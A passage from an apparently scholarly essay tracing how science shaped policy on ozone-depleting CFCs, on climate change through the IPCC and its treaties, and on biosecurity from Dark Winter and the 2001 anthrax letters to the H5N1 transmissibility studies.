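In March 1985, before the report appeared, diplomats agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed countries to cooperate on research, monitoring and the exchange of information. The convention set no limits on any chemical and mentioned CFCs only in an annex listing substances that might affect the ozone layer. An accompanying non-binding resolution, quoted by Grundmann, urged states to control their CFC emissions "to the maximum extent practicable". But the convention gave governments a framework to which they could add a protocol with binding limits.

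### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone above their station at Halley Bay was falling every Antarctic spring to about 40% below its level in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed so implausible. Scientists had expected a slow, slight thinning over many decades, and no model had predicted a collapse in one region.

The models had left out the effect of extreme cold. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air, and thin clouds form in it high in the stratosphere. Chlorine compounds react with the cloud particles in ways that let ozone disappear much faster. The ozone loss was also far out of proportion to the rise in chlorine. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 parts per billion with no visible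 effect, and then the ozone collapsed.

Andersen and colleagues state that instruments on the American satellite Nimbus 7 registered low ozone in the Antarctic spring of 1982. The processing software flagged very low values as suspect but did not delete them, although many accounts, including Benedick's, say that American satellites missed the hole because their computers automatically rejected such readings as errors. In 1986 Stolarski and colleagues at NASA used the satellite's records to trace the loss back to 1979. Measurements on the ground also existed for years before anyone drew the right conclusion from them. Several Antarctic stations recorded a drop of about 20% in 1981 but did not publish it or check with each other. Japanese scientists published in 1984 but did not recognise what they had found. The researchers closest to policy were not following Antarctic data, because their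 theory gave them no reason to.

The ozone hole meets most of the strict definition of a focusing event. The loss had built up over years, but news of it came suddenly, showed that serious harm was possible, and reached the public and officials at nearly the same time. NASA's images made the hole easy to picture. "Hole" was a more alarming word than "depletion", and Grundmann credits Rowland with coining the phrase "ozone hole". A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump". Seventy-nine environmental groups from Europe and America called in 1986 for an end to CFCs within ten years.

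### Montreal and the proof that followed

Negotiations on a protocol began in late 1986. The United States favoured strong controls, and the European Community was the main opponent. European companies strongly influenced their governments' position, and Benedick recalls coming across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. In February 1987 the Austrian diplomat Winfried Lang, who chaired the talks, thought a cut of no more than 10 to 20% was feasible over the next decade.

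On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century, controlled halons (related chemicals containing bromine), and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. It also set up independent expert panels to advise on regular revisions. The gene-splicing guidelines were also expected to change, but they became looser as fears faded, while the protocol became much stricter.

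The evidence came soon after countries signed the treaty. During the final negotiations, scientists were flying a converted spy plane and a DC-8 through the Antarctic stratosphere. About two weeks after the signing, they announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. They had detected chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms halfway through the cycle that destroys ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that re-examined all the earlier measurements, reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986, and by up to 6% in winter.

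Benedick says the panel implicated CFCs "beyond dispute", while Grundmann says it agreed that ozone had declined but not on why. Benedick seems right about the Antarctic, where aircraft measurements had tied the hole to chlorine, and Grundmann about the north, where Maxwell and Briscoe describe the losses as still unexplained when the panel reported. On either account, governments had accepted real costs at least six months before anyone could show them ozone depletion above their own citizens.

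DuPont announced within days of the panel's report that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Governments meeting in London in 1990 agreed to end production by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries switch. Later amendments raised the number of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

### How much did the hole sway the negotiators?

The diplomacy began before the ozone hole was reported. A group of countries had proposed controls on CFCs in 1984, and governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention before the British paper appeared. The hole did not serve as proof in the negotiations either. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, it had no accepted explanation, and most scientists still regarded it as an anomaly that might have a natural cause.

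Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the fear caused by the ozone hole drove the Montreal process, making the hole a political trigger but not a scientific one. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said in 1986 that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. His officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

The treaty's terms help us judge between these two views. A 50% cut over more than a decade made sense as insurance against the slow loss that the models predicted, which would come mainly from growing production, but it would have made little sense to negotiators who believed that CFCs had already made a hole in the ozone layer. Once scientists had linked the hole to chlorine, governments moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out within three years. The hole probably persuaded companies and reluctant governments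 to negotiate by making strict American rules look likely, while the older models still shaped what the negotiators agreed.

### Expert community or commercial interest?

Benedick calls the role of scientists "indispensable". Haas, who conducted more than 35 interviews and consulted United Nations and State Department files, credits an epistemic community, the kind of expert network his theory describes. This community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both draw up their policies. In his view, its most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because that changed the situation facing everyone else.

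Grundmann disputes this history, arguing in *Transnational Policy Networks* that, strictly speaking, no such community existed before the joint assessments. A few outspoken scientists, above all Rowland, demanded a ban while others still disputed the science. Many colleagues considered Rowland an extremist, but these scientists gained credibility when the ozone hole appeared. Grundmann thinks public pressure mattered more than scientific agreement, and points out that the *New York Times* ran eight articles in the weeks before Montreal while the German press ran two. American campaigners were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. Lang remembered the American delegation using the media to raise expectations, but he left open whether this influenced the Europeans or they had changed their minds on their own.

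Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise the producers' financial motives. The spray-can ban had left American producers with too many factories, and the price of CFCs stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers had no reason to pay such prices while CFCs remained legal, so producers needed governments to create a market for substitutes. DuPont also feared strict rules at home that would not apply to its foreign rivals. Grundmann adds that American producers had complained since the ban that the Europeans had an unfair advantage, and wanted a treaty to remove it.

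A comparison between the United States and Europe supports the commercial explanation. The Americans pressed for controls on CFCs, while the Europeans resisted them, citing scientific uncertainty. This split matches the producers' commercial interests, since European companies were still selling CFCs for spray cans and their American competitors had lost that business. Differences in knowledge cannot explain it, because both sides had the same research, and the European Commission had even helped to sponsor *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*.

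The timing of DuPont's change of mind suggests that profit alone does not explain it. CFCs had been barely profitable since the late 1970s, and the company had already identified possible substitutes by then. If profit had been enough, DuPont could have welcomed the EPA's plan in 1980. Instead it fought the plan and later stopped its research on substitutes, after spending about $70 million on it, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

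In June 1986 DuPont scientists Joe Steed and Mack McFarland ran models similar to those in a 1985 WMO report, using new figures for the growth of CFC production. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Senior managers accepted the scientists' advice to cap production, and in September the company announced its support for international limits. The research therefore reached DuPont both through its own scientists and through the threat of regulation, which depended on what scientists were saying in public.

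A DuPont executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week in 1988 when the company decided on its phase-out. This may be literally true, but Maxwell and Briscoe show that the company had settled its commercial direction two years earlier. A competitor at the British company ICI saw no major change of position in the announcement. DuPont still preferred the treaty to stricter domestic rules, and wanted a transition of twenty to thirty years when the EPA wanted ten. The company also had no guarantee of profiting from the phase-out. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for DuPont's substitute, and Congress taxed the windfall from the remaining CFC sales.

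Benedick himself gave some of the best evidence that domestic rules mattered. At a hearing in May 1987, Senator John Chafee asked him whether Chafee's own bills on CFCs had helped in negotiating a strong treaty, and Benedick said that they had. His answer deserves more weight than most later recollections because he was the leading witness for the scientific explanation and gave it during the talks.

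Commercial interest explains much about which governments wanted a treaty and why its first version was moderate, but not why anyone wanted to regulate CFCs. Without the 1974 calculation, there would have been no spray-can ban and so no complaint about unfair competition, and the British team that reported the ozone hole in 1985 would have had no obvious explanation for it. Scientists might have worked out the chemistry after finding the hole, but they would have started years later, with more chlorine already in the air. The research made a large difference, though partly by changing what was profitable.

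### Who could say what was feasible?

Throughout these years the industry also argued that nobody could do without CFCs. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, by the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two 1979 studies of how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs. The RAND Corporation concluded that 25% was the most the country could achieve at any price, and a National Academy committee put the limit at 50%. Parson explains that supporters of deeper cuts could not refute these figures because the people who knew the equipment worked for the companies, and no company wants to lend its best engineers to help regulators restrict it.

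Some of the claims were wrong. Andersen and colleagues note that European manufacturers said they had no alternative to CFCs in their spray cans while they were selling CFC-free sprays in the United States.

The organisers of the technology panel created under the Montreal Protocol recruited engineers mainly from companies that used CFCs. Until 1990 they excluded experts from the companies that made CFCs, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction. The engineers were divided into groups by use, such as refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and each group assessed particular substitutes. Weak or self-serving claims seldom survived, because the members knew enough to challenge one another and their employers wanted different things. The panel repeatedly reported that countries could make deeper and faster cuts than people had thought, and its estimates usually proved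 accurate or slightly cautious.

Parson attributes the panel's success largely to its timing. When it began work, governments had already adopted the 50% cut without an honest assessment of its feasibility, and companies urgently needed to find out how to comply. Engineers took solutions back to their companies, and voluntary reductions stayed ahead of the legal requirements. Where companies still believed they could block further controls, they sent less capable people and the reports were poor.

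His argument explains the later tightening better than the treaty itself, which governments signed before the panel existed. When they signed, the industry had conceded that it could develop substitutes within about five years. In 1987 experts assembled by the EPA had also estimated that the substitutes would cost only three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for less than two dollars a kilogram. This was a small part of the final price of most products.

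Even with the panels, governments still depended on companies. Falkner calls this dependence "technological power". Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes, so the investment plans of a few chemical firms largely determined what seemed possible. Those firms favoured chemicals closely related to CFCs. They expanded production of one, HCFC-22, although scientists warned as early as 1988 that it might soon be unacceptable. Governments had to bring all HCFCs under control in 1992. Hydrofluorocarbons, another family of these chemicals, do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, and governments agreed to reduce them only in 2016.

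### Recovery so far

By 2017 countries had phased out 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, according to Andersen and colleagues. But the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* notes that certain CFCs that factories still use as raw material are escaping in larger amounts than expected.

The size of the ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to recovery because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons for 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles (25 million square kilometres) between 7 September and 13 October. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex, but the ozone loss inside the hole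 was less severe than in the record years.

The amount of chlorine and bromine is a steadier measure. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, calculates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemicals at their peak. The 1974 warning reached the last of the five levels because the measures it led to have reduced the harm. The 2022 international assessment projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

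## Why did climate models put warming on the agenda without settling policy?

Many of the scientists and diplomats who had worked on ozone expected the next treaty to address global warming. The science of warming was older than that of ozone loss. In the 1860s, John Tyndall had raised the idea that carbon dioxide could warm the Earth, and instruments had recorded the gas building up in the air since 1958. The forecasts also turned out to be good. But the climate change convention that governments signed in 1992 set no binding limits on emissions.

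### What a climate model computed

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs some of this radiation and sends part of it back down. As the gas builds up, the planet takes in more energy than it loses, and it warms until the two are equal again. Early climate models calculated how large this warming would be.

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, who worked for the American government, used a model that represented the atmosphere as a single column of air. The model calculated how much radiation each layer absorbed and gave off, moved heat upwards wherever the air became unstable, and repeated the calculation until the temperatures stopped changing. When they doubled the carbon dioxide in the model, the temperature rose by about 2°C.

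This figure is an estimate of climate sensitivity, the average warming of the Earth's surface once the climate has fully adjusted to a doubling of carbon dioxide. Charney, Arakawa and colleagues explained why sensitivity is hard to estimate precisely in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre, which they thought correct to within 25%. The climate's response is much harder to calculate. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps still more heat, while extra low cloud could offset some of the warming.

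By then there were three-dimensional models that also calculated winds and moisture around the globe. The more realistic ones predicted 2 to 3.5°C of warming. Charney's group allowed a wider margin for error and settled on 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The 3°C estimate works out to about three-quarters of a degree for each extra watt per square metre. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. Its 2021 report narrowed this to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

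### How the models reached Washington

In 1965 a panel of scientists told President Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could noticeably change the climate by 2000. They suggested that spreading reflective particles over the ocean might offset the warming, but did not propose burning less fuel. For the next decade or so, research on the subject had little to do with politics.

The energy crisis changed that. President Carter wanted the United States to rely more on its own coal, and in July 1979 he proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and shale. These synthetic fuels would release more carbon dioxide than the mix of fuels the country already burned.

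In 1977 JASON, a group of scientists who usually advised the government on defence, began studying the climate out of their own interest and without a sponsor. Their simple model predicted that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 2 to 3°C of warming, with 10°C at the poles. According to *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010), climate specialists thought the model was too simple. The JASON scientists themselves wrote that it was too early for "far-reaching actions".

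Their lead author, the geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, was less patient. He worked with Rafe Pomerance, an environmental lobbyist, to bring the findings to officials, and wrote an article in the Washington Post opposing subsidies for synthetic fuels. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whom the West German chancellor had recently warned about the problem, noticed the article and asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. This account comes from an article by Pomerance and may give the advocates too much credit. According to the preface to the Charney report, the request came from the director of the White House science office.

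Jule Charney, a meteorologist, and eight colleagues met for five days that July. They considered only how well anyone could predict the climate if the future amount of carbon dioxide were known. They looked for an overlooked effect that would make the warming negligible and found none. They also warned that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so that by the time people noticed a change, a much larger one would be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the Academy's climate board, drew the political conclusion in his foreword: "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

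The report impressed fewer people at the time than its later fame suggests. Nierenberg and colleagues found that Suomi's own board complained of "hurried and irregular procedures", and that the White House asked for a further study before examining this one. In April 1980 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, reacted angrily to another agency's draft on carbon dioxide. He said that alarming the public during an energy crisis about hazards that were "so speculative and uncertain" was a disservice. Congress passed the synthetic fuels programme that year and, in the same law, ordered the Academy to study carbon dioxide thoroughly.

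The Academy published the result, *Changing Climate*, in 1983. Its committee, under the physicist William Nierenberg, expected warming but recommended more research and no immediate change in energy policy. One member, the economist Thomas Schelling, wrote that the Soviet Union, China and the United States had a "negligible" chance of agreeing to restrict fossil fuels.

The historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued in 2008 that Nierenberg had played down the concerns of the committee's physical scientists, partly for political reasons. Nierenberg's son and his colleagues reply that the whole committee agreed to the conclusions. They have an obvious interest, but they are right that neither JASON nor Charney's group had called for cuts in emissions. Even a more alarming EPA report concluded that no short-term change in energy policy was possible. It is therefore hard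 to believe that the 1983 report broke with an existing consensus for action, though the physical scientists might have written a more worried summary themselves.

### What changed at Villach

In October 1985, 89 scientists from 29 countries met at Villach in Austria. They declared that government policies on energy and fossil fuels could profoundly affect the speed of future warming, and asked the meeting's international sponsors to consider a global convention if necessary. Many accounts credit Villach with establishing the scientific consensus that moved climate change into politics.

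Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, compared the Villach conclusions with earlier assessments and interviewed several participants. She found little new science in the conclusions. Conference participants expected doubled carbon dioxide to cause 1.5 to 4.5°C of warming, the same range Charney had given. Scientists at an earlier Villach meeting in 1980 had also given that range and said it was too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide.

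The participants remembered being surprised that methane, nitrous oxide, CFCs and other gases were together almost as important as carbon dioxide, so the equivalent of its doubling could arrive by 2030. Jill Jaeger, who helped to edit the background report, recalled people realising that large changes could come within their own lifetimes. But earlier assessments, including the cautious one of 1983, had also discussed these gases, and Charney's group had already projected that carbon dioxide alone would double by about 2030 if fuel use kept growing by 4% a year. After Villach the debate soon returned to carbon dioxide and energy, and Franz notes that no coalitions of cattle ranchers or rice farmers joined it. She concludes that the finding mattered mainly as a reason to call for urgent action.

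The participants were different from those at earlier meetings. The scientists attended as individuals, and the organisers asked them to set aside their countries' interests, which national committees could not easily do. Alongside the climate specialists were biologists and engineers, many of them government employees, who were used to thinking about practical consequences. The chairman, James Bruce, was a Canadian official. A representative of Alberta had asked him whether the province was "throwing good money after bad" by bailing out farms in a drought. If the climate was changing, people who designed dams or supported farms could no longer use past weather as a guide.

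The politics also looked more promising. Governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention on ozone seven months earlier, and Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, wanted to broker another treaty. Thomas Malone, an American scientist who had urged Congress to show "caution not panic" in 1984, told the meeting he had changed his mind and thought it was time to start work on a convention.

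Franz's comparison is strong evidence against the linear model, because scientists gave opposite advice within five years on the basis of much the same numbers. The research in those years was not necessarily wasted, since better methods kept producing the same result, which must have made it easier for cautious people to speak up.

The conference did not try to publicise its conclusions, but individuals did. One participant, Gordon Goodman, reportedly drafted the climate passages of *Our Common Future*, the widely read 1987 report of a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland. Officials from the US Department of Energy thought the conclusions were too strong, and their loud complaints at home drew more attention to the conclusions. Goodman and two other scientists organised workshops in 1987 to turn the warning into targets. The participants chose a limit of 0.1°C of warming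 per decade, based mainly on how fast trees and other species could adapt, and calculated that meeting it could require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by up to 66%.

### The summer of 1988 and the founding of the IPCC

On 23 June 1988, during a severe heat wave, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human activity was already warming the climate. A few days later, a conference on the atmosphere in Toronto drew so many journalists that the organisers had to add press rooms. The 341 delegates called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

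The heat wave was a focusing event, although one hot summer is weak evidence of a trend over decades. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist who favoured action, complained that most news stories had very little scientific content. The Toronto target also had little basis in the science, since the 1987 workshops had pointed to a cut more than three times as large. Some of the people Franz interviewed said the conference's energy group thought efficiency could cut emissions by 10% and cleaner sources by another 10%. Others remembered the target as the work of environmental groups, or as a compromise between the scientists' figure and doing almost nothing. The workshops did contribute the idea of having a target and a date, which campaigners and some governments continued to use.

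The IPCC was founded later that year, and has since served as a model for international assessments of AI. People who helped create it wanted it for conflicting reasons. Until then, the sponsors of Villach had relied on a small advisory group of experts they had nominated. By his own account, Benedick, the ozone negotiator, proposed a formal international assessment in the summer of 1987 because he thought governments would find a larger and more varied group of scientists more credible. Some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental measures also liked the idea, he recalled, because they expected it to give governments more control over the science, which was what environmental groups feared.

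Franz's account better supports the second motive. The Department of Energy had objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report, while the EPA and the State Department wanted to negotiate a convention. They compromised on a panel of scientists nominated by governments. The panel could still serve both purposes, because a government will find it harder to dismiss a report from a panel it helped choose.

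If the IPCC was meant to keep the findings mild, it failed, because scientists working with it soon estimated that stabilising the climate would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by more than 60%. Grundmann suggested in 2002 that the panel had weakened the case for action in another way, by making outspoken scientists like Hansen and Schneider rarer. Governments negotiate the wording of its summaries, and its authors stayed within the official consensus. When a draft leaked to the press in 1999, the leaders of one working group told its authors to answer questions with "no comment". Sceptics were under no such rule, and in Grundmann's view they faced only a cautious committee, whereas the CFC industry had faced an outspoken scientist, Sherwood Rowland.

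In 1992 governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. The treaty aimed to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but it did not define that level. The warning had reached the third level, adoption, in a form that required little of anyone. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 industrial countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels, but the United States withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own pledge.

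### How accurate were the projections?

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), checked old forecasts against later temperatures. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both projected global temperatures over time and the carbon dioxide levels behind them, then added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared each of the 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with what happened between its publication and 2017, or the year the projection ended.

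A projection can fail because the model gets the physics wrong or because its users guess wrongly about future emissions, which depend on economics and politics. Hausfather and colleagues therefore ran two tests. The first compared the projected and observed rates of warming. The second compared the amount of warming for a given amount of extra heating, using the formula

implied response = F × ΔT / ΔF

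Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in heating caused by human activity, and F is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide, set at 3.7 watts per square metre. The ratio shows how strongly a model warms in response to added heating, whatever emissions its users assumed.

On the first test, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, while four predicted too much warming and three too little. On the second test, 14 were consistent. The scenario that Hansen called the most plausible in 1988 projected warming about 54% faster than observed, but it passed the second test. Most of its error came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs. This may be partly because Hansen did not foresee how well the Montreal Protocol would work.

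These results are impressive, especially for the 1970s, when many people thought the world had been cooling for decades. But some of the early models were right partly by luck, because two errors partly offset each other. They left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made them react too strongly, and every gas except carbon dioxide, which made the heating too weak. "Consistent" is also a generous standard, because it means only that the difference between forecast and observation could be zero within the margin of error, which is wide over short periods. The study also covers only global average temperature. Charney's group had said that models could not yet predict regional changes, which farmers and ministers most need to know about.

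Nor could anyone have run these tests in 1988. Decision-makers then had a range of forecasts and no record by which to judge them.

### Why good forecasts did not bring matching action

Uncertainty partly explains why climate models did not settle policy. Grundmann points out that warming could be anything from a minor problem to a catastrophe, depending on the true climate sensitivity. Countries that opposed strict limits before Kyoto cited this uncertainty. But forecasts of ozone loss had been at least as uncertain, and governments acted on them anyway.

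The costs of controlling CFCs and limiting greenhouse gases were very different. *International Regime Formation*, Rowlands's doctoral thesis on ozone depletion and climate change up to the end of 1991, proposes that a treaty on such a problem needs scientific consensus, costs that each country can tolerate at home, and terms that rich and poor countries both accept as fair. By 1988, every industrial country could tolerate the cost of controlling CFCs. In 1991, some still found the cost of limiting greenhouse gases intolerable, and rich and poor countries disagreed about who should pay.

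CFCs were a small part of the world economy, and five companies in four countries dominated production, while carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles, factories and buildings everywhere. Ozone negotiations could begin without much involvement from poorer countries, but a climate agreement had to include them eventually, and China later overtook the United States as the largest emitter. Substitutes for CFCs in spray cans were already on sale in the 1970s, but nothing then could replace coal and oil as cheaply or as widely.

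Opposition to climate policy was also larger and better organised than opposition to CFC controls had been. American groups such as the Global Climate Coalition and the Western Fuels Association funded scientists who attacked the IPCC's findings. The CFC industry had lobbied too, but DuPont led the market, and when it changed its position other companies followed. No energy company had that much influence. BP came out in favour of gradual emissions cuts in 1997, but that year the United States Senate made clear that it would not accept binding ones.

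Benedick partly blames environmental groups. He thinks they provoked the affected industries by exaggerating the danger after the hot summer of 1988, and that Americans lost interest when the predicted disasters did not come soon.

In 2002 Grundmann also attributed the weak American response to a lack of public attention, which he measured by counting news stories, but his own figures cast doubt on this explanation. During the Kyoto talks, American news outlets ran about three times as many climate stories per outlet as British ones, and the *New York Times* published about as many as leading British and German papers. Yet the Senate was no more willing to accept limits. In the ozone case, publicity had added to the pressure on companies that already saw a way to profit from regulation, and few energy companies were in that position.

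### Tame and wicked problems

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber distinguished tame problems from wicked ones. A tame problem, such as a chess puzzle, may be difficult, but people agree on what would count as a solution and can tell when they have found it. With a wicked problem, such as crime or poor education, people disagree about what the problem is and what success would be, so governments can manage it but never solve it for good.

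Grundmann argued in 2018 that ozone depletion was a "tame" problem, whereas climate change is a "wicked" one. To protect the ozone layer, governments could either regulate the chemicals that damaged it or wait, and they could measure success by the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere. For climate change, people disagree about what level of carbon dioxide is safe, and hardly anyone proposes returning to the pre-industrial level. Grundmann lists twelve proposed remedies, including nuclear power, carbon taxes, vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism. Many of them conflict, and no scientific panel could choose between them because they involve different views of how people should live. He therefore advises against trying to draw lessons for climate policy from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

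One of the best replies comes from Grundmann, who argued in 2002 that the ozone problem looks simple only in retrospect. For many uses, alternatives to CFCs reached the market only after governments forced companies to look for them. If so, a firm commitment to solving a problem can make it easier to solve. He accepted that more companies will defend fossil fuels than defended CFCs, but pointed out that more companies also stand to gain from replacing fossil fuels.

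The reply is right about ozone but less convincing about climate. Grundmann cited Europe's progress with renewable energy as evidence that large emissions cuts were possible. He conceded in a footnote that only Britain and Germany had cut emissions significantly, and that they did so largely because Britain closed its coal mines and East Germany's economy collapsed.

His later article makes a more practical proposal, to break climate change into smaller problems, such as steel, cement and electricity, and give each its own measure of success. The engineers who advised on the Montreal Protocol worked in much the same way, but their companies already had a legal deadline.

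## How did imagined epidemics and unmade organisms shape biosecurity policy?

Biosecurity means stopping people from stealing, misusing or deliberately releasing dangerous microbes and toxins. Specialists in the field warn about attacks that may never come and, more recently, about organisms that nobody has made. Officials therefore have little evidence for judging these warnings, whereas climate modellers could eventually check their forecasts against measured temperatures. Some of the warnings helped to direct billions of dollars, while others led only to unenforced advice for almost twenty years.

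### A thriller, an exercise and the anthrax letters

Joshua Lederberg, one of the few people who opposed the 1975 Asilomar statement on gene splicing, had been warning about germ weapons since the 1960s. He wrote about them in a newspaper column, and in 1970 he told disarmament negotiators in Geneva that molecular biology could make such weapons far more dangerous. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention two years later. But President Nixon had already renounced American germ weapons in 1969, largely because his advisers thought they added little to nuclear ones, so Lederberg deserves at most a share of the credit.

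By the 1990s Joshua Lederberg was warning about bioterrorism. In early 1998 President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, Richard Preston's thriller about an attack on New York with an engineered virus, and asked intelligence experts whether it was plausible. That April, Lederberg and several other specialists briefed Clinton at the White House. In May he announced that the government would stockpile medicines and vaccines for civilians, and Congress provided about $51 million for the first year.

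Germ attacks were already on the American policy agenda before the novel, though the dates fit the popular story that it changed policy. A Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, after trying and failing to spread anthrax. Iraq admitted to a germ weapons programme the same year, and in 1996 Congress passed a law to train American cities for such attacks. The novel probably made an existing worry vivid to one reader with the power to act, and the specialists then suggested what he could do about it.

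In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and three other institutes staged Dark Winter, a two-day exercise in which terrorists release smallpox in three American states. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. The players had about 12 million doses of vaccine, far too few, and by the end the imaginary epidemic had reached 25 states and killed 1,000 people. The designers assumed that each early case would infect ten others. Many estimates from past outbreaks are five or fewer, so critics thought the exercise made a catastrophe nearly inevitable.

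A House subcommittee held a hearing on Dark Winter in July, and Vice President Cheney reportedly saw a video of it on 20 September, nine days after the attacks on New York and Washington. By then someone had mailed the first of the anthrax letters that would kill five people and make 17 others ill.

Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from around half a billion dollars a year before the anthrax letters of 2001 to several billion by 2003. In 2004 Congress set aside a further $5.6 billion over ten years for drugs and vaccines. On its own, the Dark Winter exercise had led only to a hearing, so the attacks must account for most of the increase and for its speed.

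After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, and nothing in the letters pointed to smallpox, which had been eradicated by 1980. The order makes more sense as the result of years of planning for a smallpox attack than as a response to the letters. That planning began before Dark Winter, as the government had ordered 40 million doses nine months before the exercise.

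The government had more trouble using the smallpox vaccine than buying it. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers, but only about 40,000 took part. The vaccine had known side effects, and nobody had caught smallpox for more than twenty years.

### Did biodefence take money from ordinary diseases?

In March 2005 more than 700 microbiologists complained in an open letter to the NIH that it was putting biodefence ahead of diseases that mattered more to public health. By their count, grants to study a handful of bacteria considered likely weapons had risen about fifteenfold since the late 1990s, while grants to study other disease-causing microbes had fallen by more than a quarter.

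The NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, and Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute, replied that Congress had provided the biodefence money on top of the ordinary budget and would not have provided it for other research. They were probably right about Congress, but a microbiologist who switched to anthrax still had to give up other work.

The trade-off was clearer in the national stockpile, which had to cover every kind of emergency from one limited budget. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of that budget for much of the previous decade. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had far too few masks. But a vaccine the government had helped develop for a smallpox attack became the main vaccine against mpox, a related disease, in the global outbreak of 2022. Preparing for an imagined epidemic can protect people from a real one only if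 the same supplies work against both.

### Advice without force

Other experts were more worried about what biologists might publish. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had unintentionally made a mouse virus deadlier, and in 2002 an American team assembled a working poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The poliovirus result did not surprise virologists, but it showed that people could make some viruses without starting from a sample. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, said he meant it as a warning.

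In 2004 a National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone did them, such as making a microbe more transmissible or resistant to vaccines. The committee wanted the local committees that already oversaw gene splicing to do these reviews. It also proposed a national advisory board, and within months the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

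The board could only recommend rules. In 2007 it proposed a national system for overseeing dual-use research, but the government did not adopt one for almost five years.

In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had engineered H5N1 bird flu to spread easily between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin soon presented similar work. The NIH had funded both studies to learn how easily the virus could naturally become a greater threat. Rozell (2020) explains in *Dangerous Science* that people were frightened because estimates of H5N1's death rate in humans ranged from 1 to 60%, while the 1918 influenza had killed tens of millions with a death rate of 2 to 5%.

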